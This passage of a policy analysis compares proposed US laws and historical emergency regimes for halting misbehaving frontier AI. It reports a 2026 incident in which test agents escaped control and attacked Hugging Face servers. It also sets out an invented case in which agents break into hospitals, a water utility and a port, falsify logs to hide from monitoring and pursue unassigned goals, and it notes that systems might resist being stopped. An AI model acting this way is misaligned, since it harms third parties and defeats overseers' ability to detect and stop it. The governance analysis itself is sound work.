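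The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order. It would require the secretary to report to Congress on each order, but sets no deadline for doing so.

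CISA would have to do much of this work with the staff it has left. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in 2027, including more than $60 million to fill critical posts (MeriTalk). The total is about $77 million more than the year before. The money would help, but general cyber defenders would still need people who understand why a model is misbehaving. The obvious candidates work at CAISSI, which the Kill Switch Act does not mention. The institute could contribute only if the commerce secretary included it in the consultation.

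### A suspension by the commerce secretary

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House on the same day. It would give the power to the Commerce Department and set many more rules for its use. It would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would impose heavier duties on bigger companies.

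Such a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary for AI security, starting when it has good reason to believe the incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million a day. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so this definition is wider than California's.

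The largest developers would also have to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the government. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A verifier that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The technical body with the duty to warn would therefore be a private firm paid by the developer.

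The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary's order could cover development and use inside the company as well as public release. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs.

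The bill separates urgent orders from considered ones:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Chance for the developer to respond | Before the order, unless the danger leaves no time | An expedited hearing, if it applied for one |
| Expiry | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
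| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order exists | Federal district court in Washington |

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

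FRONTIER would also restrict the president. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), federal actors could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency section. This seems aimed at improvised measures such as June's export controls. An administration could still cite espionage or military use as its reason, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

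The bill gives expert advice less weight than its detail suggests. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary and must consult this official, but does not need the official's agreement. A technical assessment must accompany a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The bill does not mention CAISSI, although an earlier and much larger draft began with a subtitle on the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

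The Kill Switch Act sets a low threshold and gives the secretary of homeland security wide discretion, so it is more likely than FRONTIER to authorise an order against a model that has escaped control but not yet hurt anyone. FRONTIER sets a high threshold, but it is better at ending an order because the commerce secretary must justify it again every three months. A combined law could use the Kill Switch Act's milder and quicker measures with FRONTIER's deadlines.

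### Review before release, and Anthropic's alternative

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

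Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances is reasonable, but CAISSI is a government body and could hold them. Choosing the NSA would also make it harder for the public to check the findings. The bill covers releases rather than emergencies, but it could still apply after an incident. A model that its developer has repaired might count as substantially modified and could then stay offline for up to two more months.

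Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a threshold similar to FRONTIER's, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. An independent judge would be a check on an administration with a grudge, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon. But going to court takes time, and judges tend to defer to the government when it claims an emergency. FRONTIER lets the government act first and face the court later, which seems safer for agents that are already spreading, provided the order does lapse.

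### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by the start of December. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. The American AI Security Act went to the Intelligence Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee.

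The FRONTIER Act went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). Trahan is now rewriting it, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. She may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says her new outline would keep stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would override state rules on incident reporting. She had not published the full revised bill, so the July deadlines and thresholds could still change.

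Any bill that does not pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The incoming Democratic majorities improve the prospects for some kind of law but do not guarantee one. Lau and colleagues put those majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither is large enough to override a presidential veto, and the Senate majority falls short of the 60 votes that most bills need there.

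The five powers would be distributed as follows. The American AI Security Act is absent because it deals with releases.

| Regime | Warn | Declare an emergency | Order measures | End them | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer, scientific panel | No separate step | Commission | Commission or EU courts | No independent body named |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services, in an anonymised yearly summary |
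| Britain | Developer or institute, voluntarily | Ministers, under general emergency law | Ministers, inside Britain | Ministers, Parliament or lapse | No body named for AI |
| China | Operator of the affected network | Government authorities | Government and regulators | The same authorities | Operator's report to the authorities |
| Kill Switch Act (pending) | Developer | Homeland security secretary | The same secretary | The same secretary or a court | The secretary reports to Congress |
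| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developer, private verifiers | Commerce secretary | The same secretary | The same secretary, a court or lapse | The secretary reports to Congress |

Under both American bills, the official who declares an emergency would also choose the measures, an arrangement that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen criticised at the WHO. The same official would write the account of what happened. Congress could hold its own inquiry, but neither bill creates an independent investigator.

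### Would the bills have covered July's breach?

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, even though Lieu cited runaway models as the reason for it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and July's attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill concerns systems that a company offers to others, and that OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. Anadolu Agency, too, treats the breach as a warning rather than an event that would necessarily have triggered the law.

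A government lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not OpenAI's controlled environment. Some of the agents also ran on a commercial model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their exercise when they broke in. Nobody should have to settle that dispute during an attack.

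The exclusion sensibly protects tests in which developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception to see what they will do. A law that treated every such result as an incident would discourage this testing. Congress could keep that protection and close the gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The law would also need to cover models that a company uses internally.

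FRONTIER already does both to a large extent. Its exception for tests applies only to deception, not to loss of control, and its emergency orders can cover internal use. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report July's breach, but it is less clear when the 72 hours would have started. On 27 June, staff had linked a security alarm to agents in a test, which arguably gave OpenAI good reason to believe that it had lost control of them. On that reading, which OpenAI would presumably have disputed, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department by 30 June, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

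A suspension would have been harder to justify, because the commerce secretary would have needed to show a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary might have shown this by pointing to what the same agents could do to a hospital or a bank, but the case would have been debatable given only the evidence available on 20 July.

### An invented incident in three countries

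The following case is invented. One morning in mid-December 2026, engineers at a large Californian AI company discover that several hundred of its agents have broken into a hospital group in Germany, a water company in Britain and a port operator in China. The agents were working for paying customers when they did this. They used stolen passwords and falsified the company's logs to hide what they were doing. Nobody has been hurt so far, and nobody knows why the agents did it.

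The company is big enough to fall under every law and bill described above, and has signed the EU code. The clocks start when it learns the relevant facts:

| Deadline | Whom the company must tell now | Whom it would also have to tell under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger (California) | Law enforcement, if lives are in imminent danger (FRONTIER) |
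| 2 days | AI Office, if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption (EU code) | |
| 72 hours | | Commerce Department (FRONTIER) |
| 5 days | AI Office, for a serious cybersecurity breach (EU code) | |
| 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services, if the incident qualifies | Homeland Security (Kill Switch Act) |

At hour 6, the company does not yet have to report to any government, and only its own engineers can stop its agents quickly. Chinese authorities may already know more than American ones, because the port operator must report a serious intrusion within an hour of noticing it. Chinese authorities can tell the port to disconnect its systems and can block traffic from abroad, but they have no practical way to make a Californian company turn off a model.

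The American government has no dedicated power at this stage. The Commerce Department could try another export-control letter, on the same doubtful legal basis as in June. If the Kill Switch Act were in force, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown within hours, because the agents have hidden from monitoring and pursued goals that nobody gave them. The secretary could act before the company filed its report, but would need to hear of the incident from someone. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without a hearing if the danger to patients or the water supply looked serious enough.

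Officials at CAISSI and its British counterpart can call the company at hour 6, ask for the logs and offer their specialists' help. They can also try to reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model, if it is still running. The company may refuse to share anything, in which case the institutes will know little more than the victims do.

Suppose that by hour 24 the German hospitals are sending emergency patients elsewhere because doctors can't trust the records. Californian law gives the company 24 hours from learning this to tell a suitable authority, if the incident counts as a critical safety incident. Nobody has been injured, so whether it counts depends on whether the falsified logs show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company would call the authorities without waiting for its lawyers to decide. Separately, EU cybersecurity law gives the hospital group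 24 hours from its own discovery to send Germany's cyber agency an early warning.

The European Commission could now treat the matter as urgent and skip the ten working days. It would still need enough evidence to defend a recall in court, and the company's first formal report may be days away. The scientific panel could send an alert, but gathering outside experts' views also takes time. The Commission would probably ask the company to suspend the model voluntarily and prepare a decision in case the company refused.

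The institutes can do more by this point if the company has cooperated. If testers in London have reproduced the behaviour, they can tell the National Cyber Security Centre and other countries what signs to look for. They can also advise the company to take every copy of the model offline. If its managers prefer to keep serving customers, the testers can take their case to ministers, but they can't overrule the company.

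By hour 72, the affected organisations in Germany and Britain should have made fuller reports to their own authorities under existing cybersecurity rules. Under FRONTIER, the American under secretary would also have the company's report by then. The bill requires that report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and anything that later regulations add. That is too little to judge whether a shutdown is justified. Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA could learn more by subpoenaing documents and testimony.

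The institutes can have a first written assessment ready by hour 72. The British institute can publish its assessment, which would let outsiders compare the company's account with an independent one. CAISI can send its assessment to the White House and the Commerce Department, but under the restrictions in place since June, the public might never see it. Neither institute can decide when the emergency begins or ends.

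The last reports are due on day 15, which is reasonable for explaining an incident but far too late for raising an alarm. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department that can order a shutdown might be the last to receive a formal report. The drafters could easily fix this by requiring a short notice within a day and a full report later.

By then the company will want to restart. No law in force requires an institute to approve the repaired model, but the company may invite one to test it, as Anthropic did with CAISI in June. A Kill Switch order issued on the first day would still apply on day 15 unless the secretary or a court had ended it. A FRONTIER provisional order would have at most a month left.

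The company would face several definitions of the same event and several deadlines. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for one national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states (Keith). He has a good case for incident reports, since engineers should spend the first hours stopping agents rather than comparing statutes. But a single weak standard would be worse than several overlapping ones. A common form, sent once to every authority entitled to it, would save most of the effort without lowering anyone's requirements.

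### Calls between institutes and governments

The institutes already work together through an international network that dates from 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In the invented case, this would help testers in London and Washington agree on how to check for the behaviour, so neither would have to start from scratch.

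The network is based on cooperation rather than a treaty. It cannot demand a company's logs, and even a unanimous finding by its members would not oblige any government to act. China is not a member, so news of the port would have to go through another channel.

One possible route is the incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 after President Trump met Xi Jinping, as Axios reported. It might be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. Chinese officials who find American software inside a port could reasonably suspect an attack by the American state. American officials could call promptly to explain that a company had lost control of its agents and to share the technical signs needed to find them.

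Beijing might not believe the message, particularly if the evidence came only from the company or from an institute that answers to the White House. Officials could make it more credible by sending data that Chinese engineers can check. Even then, the two governments could use the channel only to share information and make requests. The Chinese government could ask Washington to have the model shut down, but under the law of December 2026 Washington might have to pass that request on to the company.

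## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for an AI institute

The table shows who held each of the five powers before, during and after each crisis, with arrows between the stages. A single entry means nothing changed.

| Case | Warn | Declare an emergency | Order measures | End them | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Affected state → WHO Secretariat → both | Affected state → WHO Secretariat, informally → Director-General | Each state → each state, with WHO travel advice → the same, under a treaty | Affected state → WHO Secretariat → Director-General, or lapse | WHO's annual report → Secretariat's own report → panels set up case by case |
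| WHO from swine flu to 2026 | States and WHO | Director-General → the same → the same, with named advisers and a higher alert level | Each state | Director-General, or lapse | Panels set up case by case |
| Mad cow disease, 1996 | National governments → the same → companies, national authorities, EFSA and the Commission | No separate step | Commission, with member states | Commission, with member states | No standing reviewer → European Parliament → no standing reviewer |
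| Fukushima, 2011 | Operator | Prime minister, at the industry ministry's request → the same → prime minister, at the regulator's request | Operator for reactors, government for residents → prime minister's office for both → operator and regulator for reactors, prime minister for residents | Prime minister | Nobody independent → inquiries by parliament and the cabinet → a new inquiry each time |
| COVID-19 at the CDC | CDC → CDC, with White House approval → CDC | CDC director → the same, under White House pressure → CDC director | CDC director → CDC in name, White House in part → CDC director, without power over evictions | CDC director → courts and White House → CDC director | Congress, auditors and courts |
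| Export controls, June 2026 | Developer and other companies | Nobody → commerce secretary, in effect → nobody by law | Developer → commerce secretary → developer, under threat of another order | Developer → commerce secretary → developer | No standing reviewer → a House committee → no standing reviewer |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Developer → Hugging Face, then OpenAI → developer, voluntarily | Nobody | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody → METR and Redwood Research, by invitation → nobody guaranteed |

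Outside nuclear safety, no technical body came out of these crises with a lasting new power to order measures. When they gained a power, it was usually to warn or to declare. The five powers barely shifted after mad cow disease, because the EU's main reform was to take scientific assessment away from the Commission. Almost every review had to be set up after the event.

Technical bodies also differed in whose wishes they carried out. Kreuder-Sonnen describes three patterns in international organisations: powerful states may act through a council of governments, a secretariat may act on its own account (as the WHO did over SARS), or powerful states may act through a secretariat. His example of the last is the Troika, the group from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund that set conditions for rescue loans in the euro crisis. The creditor governments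 wanted austerity, and the Troika demanded it in detailed lists of reforms to health care, education and labour law. From 2015 it could also review, and potentially veto, Greek bills on economic matters. The CDC's border order followed the same pattern within one country, and a government could use an AI institute this way too.

### Four explanations and the cases they fit worst

SARS suggests that a technical body gains power when people see it succeed. Fukushima fits that explanation worst, because Japan's nuclear regulator failed badly and parliament responded by giving its successor more independence and some protection from the prime minister. The EU likewise created EFSA after its scientific committees had lost public trust. An organisation's performance may still decide whether it survives, since Japan abolished the old regulator, but it doesn't tell us whether experts or politicians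 will hold more power after a failure.

Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation, proportionality, works well for the Security Council's blacklists and fairly well for swine flu. It works worst for the CDC's border order, which restricted rights far more than the ban on evictions and still outlasted it. Arguments about rights need an audience with some influence, and the expelled migrants had little. Kreuder-Sonnen built the theory for international organisations, and his essay for E-International Relations mentions only tests on the Security Council, the EU and the WHO. Even within that scope, the theory fits the Troika poorly. The Troika's conditions restricted wages and collective bargaining, yet in 2019 he thought the bailout system was becoming permanent. The EU's highest court had approved the new rescue fund mid-crisis, in 2012.

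Much of a technical body's practical authority comes from having information that others need. Governments needed the WHO's data in 2003, and retailers and ministries needed EFSA's figure for cereulide in 2026. The CDC in 2020 fits this explanation worst, because it had the epidemiologists and the White House still overrode them. The White House needed the agency's signature to close the border, not its knowledge. Expertise gives a body much less authority over people who have already decided than over people who want to know the answer.

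The interests of powerful states or executives explain the CDC's experience much better, and probably the sidelining of the American AI institute too. The WHO fits this explanation worst, because its Director-General's emergency powers survived the American withdrawal. But the WHO's case offers little reassurance about a national institute, which cannot continue without its own government's support.

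### A study of 75 organisations

These explanations come from close study of a few cases. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, looked at many more. They searched the websites of 75 major international organisations for what each did between March and June 2020, and scored each response from zero (no response) to five (taking on new tasks with new tools). Of the 75, 22 did nothing or only made statements, 35 kept to their existing work, and 18 expanded. For example, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe began providing humanitarian aid, while the International Whaling Commission did not respond.

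Staff size was one of the best predictors of an organisation's response. Debre and Dijkstra estimate that having ten times the staff was associated with 1.6 times the probability of responding in some way, but this kind of model estimates odds rather than probabilities, so the figure is only a rough guide. Organisations with a broad remit also expanded more than specialised ones. The seniority of an organisation's leader made no measurable difference, and neither did having both the United States and China as members. The membership result counts somewhat against the explanation based on powerful states, but the measure is crude, and most governing bodies met too rarely in those months for a rival power to block much.

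The study measures activity rather than legal authority, so an organisation scored highly for a new funding scheme even if its right to give orders had not changed. The data also stop in June 2020. Still, the finding about staff fits the AI cases. A large secretariat can move people to an emergency and is likely to already employ someone who understands it. The American institute is too small to do much of either, whatever powers Congress gave it.

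### How far the comparison can go

Seven cases, two of them about the same organisation, are too few to decide between four explanations. They were also included in the table because something changed or nearly did, a limit Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges in his own choice of cases. For AI there are only about five months of events, and much of the evidence about June comes from unnamed officials. Congress could make several of the "after" entries out of date within weeks. The cases are therefore more useful for showing how a particular arrangement can go wrong than for predicting who will hold power after the next crisis.

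### Where AI differs

Doctors in many countries can examine patients during an epidemic, and any competent laboratory can buy a tin of infant formula and test it. But most of the evidence about a misbehaving AI agent is in the developer's logs. Hugging Face stopped an attack on its servers without finding out whose agents were responsible.

There is also less time to respond. In 2003 the WHO first advised against travel three weeks after its global alert, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into 41 machines in less than three days. A developer has one advantage over a health ministry facing a virus, since it can switch its model off, but an agent may have left code running on other people's computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that a capable system might resist being stopped.

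Perez, a law professor, had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the main gap in cases of economic and informational harm was that nobody had the authority to order it. In cases involving agents or physical harm, the technical means were mostly missing. The proportions are rough because they rely on the models' assessments of what might have happened. If the pattern is right, a law that only says who may order a stop will help least with agents and systems that cause physical harm, which worry people most. Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents. Only seven contained a binding duty to stop a system or to maintain the ability to stop it, and none fully explained what evidence to preserve or when the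 system could restart.

Governments appear poorly prepared for this kind of emergency. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose listing many different crises and asking which government abilities each would require. In a trial covering 13 of 65 abilities, they found that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could ruin the response. They present this only as a trial of the method, and they supplied the ratings themselves, rating each ability at most twice.

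### Should the institute declare an emergency or only advise?

An expert body can declare an emergency without first explaining it to a politician. At Fukushima, more than an hour passed between the industry minister's request and the prime minister's declaration. A minister responsible for AI may need at least as long if called in the middle of the night.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen would object that a body with permanent emergency powers has reason to find emergencies. During swine flu, the WHO's highest alert set off expensive vaccine contracts for a fairly mild disease. But the WHO has also erred in the other direction, over Ebola in 2014 and in 2018 and 2019, when it was wary of offending governments whose cooperation it needed. An AI institute that tests models by invitation has the same reason to hold back. Letting it declare emergencies makes little sense unless it also has a legal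 right to see the evidence.

Swapping who declares an emergency and who acts on it would answer much of the objection. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen wanted member states to declare and the expert secretariat to act. With AI it seems better for the experts to declare and the minister to act, because the urgent question in the first hours is a factual one about what the model is doing. The declaration's automatic effects should be limited to information. The developer would have to preserve its records and admit the institute's testers, and the minister would have to give a reasoned answer within hours. None of this would take a product away from its users, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm.

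This is close to *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a proposal Xiyue (2026) posted on a forum in August. Under it, experts diagnose the incident and accountable officials decide which burdens society should bear. In the first six hours, the developer preserves evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. From then on, an independent evaluator checks the developer's account, and the report to officials includes any remaining disagreement. Xiyue calls the proposal early-stage and leaves open which law would require companies to take part.

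The institute would also need to know when to declare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that most official definitions of an AI incident require harm to have already happened, and that no widely used system collects near-misses. Under a definition based on harm, OpenAI's staff could not have classed the events of 27 June as an incident, because agents had escaped their limits but had not yet attacked anyone.

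*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more useful trigger. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The case might claim, for instance, that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have qualified. The regime would not have covered the model behind most of July's attack, because it applies only to publicly released systems and OpenAI never meant to release that one. Companies would also have a reason to write vague claims that no event could weaken, so somebody outside the company would have to approve the case.

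### Should it be able to order a shutdown?

In their trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated the ability to mobilise institutions as useful in most crises but decisive in only 4 per cent, while the ability to contain a deployed model was decisive in 32 per cent. The percentages are illustrative, but the contrast is plausible because bringing institutions together rarely stops a running program. American law already lets the chairman of the nuclear regulator issue emergency orders without waiting for the other commissioners. The argument for giving an AI institute a similar power is that its staff may be the only officials who understand the problem.

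Many people would first object that experts have no democratic mandate to cut off a service that hospitals and businesses rely on. The CDC's border order suggests a worse problem, because the administration wanted the agency's signature for the legal power that came with it. An administration with a grudge against an AI company would be just as eager to use an institute's power to shut down any company's model, and could use the institute's name to make a political decision look scientific. CAISSI would find it hard to refuse, because its officials reportedly answer informally to a White House office.

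An institute could have better protection than the CDC did. Japan's prime minister, for example, cannot dismiss the nuclear commissioners at will. This is a good argument for giving the power to a future institute with such protection, but it also means that nobody should give it to the present one. Legal protection can also fail, as President Trump's dismissal of a US nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed.

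Who should be able to order a halt depends partly on what the order would stop. OpenAI bore almost all the burden when it halted its hacking tests in July, whereas every customer of two commercial models lost access when the Commerce Department acted in June. An independent institute could reasonably have the power to pause a test or an unreleased model for a few days, because that is mostly a technical judgement about containment. A minister should decide whether to withdraw a model from the public, after receiving the institute's written assessment. Japan draws a similar line between cooling a reactor and evacuating a town, and in both systems some decisions fall on both sides of the line. For example, if the agents carrying out an attack are also serving paying customers, stopping them both contains the attack and withdraws a public service. The law should name the person who settles disputes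 over such cases, which Japan's does not, and any pause should stand until that person decides.

A power to stop something is also useless if nobody exercises it. Perez recalls an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man was trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past the marked emergency button. He later died. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but decided they didn't have to. The company's new rule is that staff must pause unless they can quickly show that an alarm is false. This probably does more good than giving another official the power to stop a test would. A law could require every developer to adopt the same rule.

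Perez also wants emergency authority over infrastructure, which would let an official order a data centre to stop running a system even if its developer could not or would not stop it. This authority would matter most once copies of a model had escaped to rented computers. It would also affect far more bystanders than an order to the developer, which is another reason to leave it to a minister.

### Should its findings come out when a minister disagrees?

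Publishing advice lets the public see who is responsible for a decision, as when the CDC's director openly overruled her vaccine advisers in 2021. By contrast, nobody outside the government could check the evaluation behind the export controls of June 2026. Under the EU court's *Pfizer* judgment, politicians may depart from scientific advice if they give reasons of comparable quality. A similar rule would suit AI and would leave the decision with the minister, but the public would need to see the advice to judge whether the reasons were adequate.

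Security is the most serious objection, because an honest account of why a model is dangerous may teach others how to misuse it. EFSA does not have this problem when it publishes a safe dose. Xiyue suggests dividing the information by who needs it. The public would learn whether access to the model is paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Only people working on a fix would receive exploit details. The institute could add its overall conclusion, how confident it is, and whether the minister followed its advice. None of that would have helped anyone break into a computer in June. A minister who wants to withhold even this much should have to name the specific risk, and someone else should check the claim later.

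Another objection is that a minister who knows the institute's findings will be published will try to influence them beforehand, by softening a draft or choosing a friendlier director. The CDC's experience supports this. Political appointees tried to alter its scientific reports before publication, and the health secretary later replaced an entire committee. A duty to publish can make such interference more tempting, so it needs to come with protection for the people who write the findings. But without publication, the minister can ignore a finding and doesn't need to interfere. An edited report at least leaves drafts that a congressional committee can request.

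Publication would also give the institute more practical authority, as it gave EFSA over cereulide. Some people will think that undemocratic, but ministers would still make the decisions. They would have to explain them, and could no longer overrule the experts without anyone noticing.

### Expiry dates, access and outside review

Emergency orders need an automatic end date. The CDC's border order, which had none from May 2020, stayed in force long after the agency wanted to end it. The agency's 2026 Ebola entry ban expires monthly, but officials kept renewing it, so a deadline alone is weak protection if the same office can routinely extend the order. For AI, the institute's pause might last 72 hours and a minister's order a few weeks, and a judge or legislative committee should have to approve each extension. If a model is still dangerous at the deadline, the government should be able to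 show that to the judge or committee.

The right to see the evidence has to exist before the incident. The outside investigators of July's breach had to work within limits that OpenAI set. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not record enough to trace what happened, especially when many agents work together. Companies would therefore have to set up better record-keeping in advance. They also cannot rely on automated monitors alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

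Under Ortega's proposal, a government agency could question the model extensively and inspect some of its internal workings and the company's documents. Developers will worry about trade secrets and users' private conversations. These concerns justify restricting who sees the material and what they may copy, but they do little to justify leaving negotiations over access until an emergency, when the company has the most to lose from what investigators might find.

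Ortega would let a government agency investigate an incident and then require every relevant developer to improve its security. Civil aviation is one of his models, but in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes the rules. This separation is worth copying because an agency that sets the safety rules will find it hard to conclude that bad rules caused an accident. An institute that tested a model and declared its safeguards strong would have the same difficulty admitting that they were weak.

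Review should therefore belong to a body that took no part in the response. The review should start automatically after a serious incident, and the body should have the power to demand records and question staff. Japan's parliamentary commission on Fukushima was independent enough to criticise the prime minister's office, but creating it required a special law. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to ask why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. A permanent investigator would cost money even in years without a serious incident, but it could use those years to study near-misses, which should be studied anyway.

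Officials also need to practise for emergencies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether authorities have run an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A useful exercise would include a missing log, a company lawyer who refuses access and a minister who can't be reached. A similar exercise before 2011 might have shown Japan's nuclear regulator that it had no video link to the plant.
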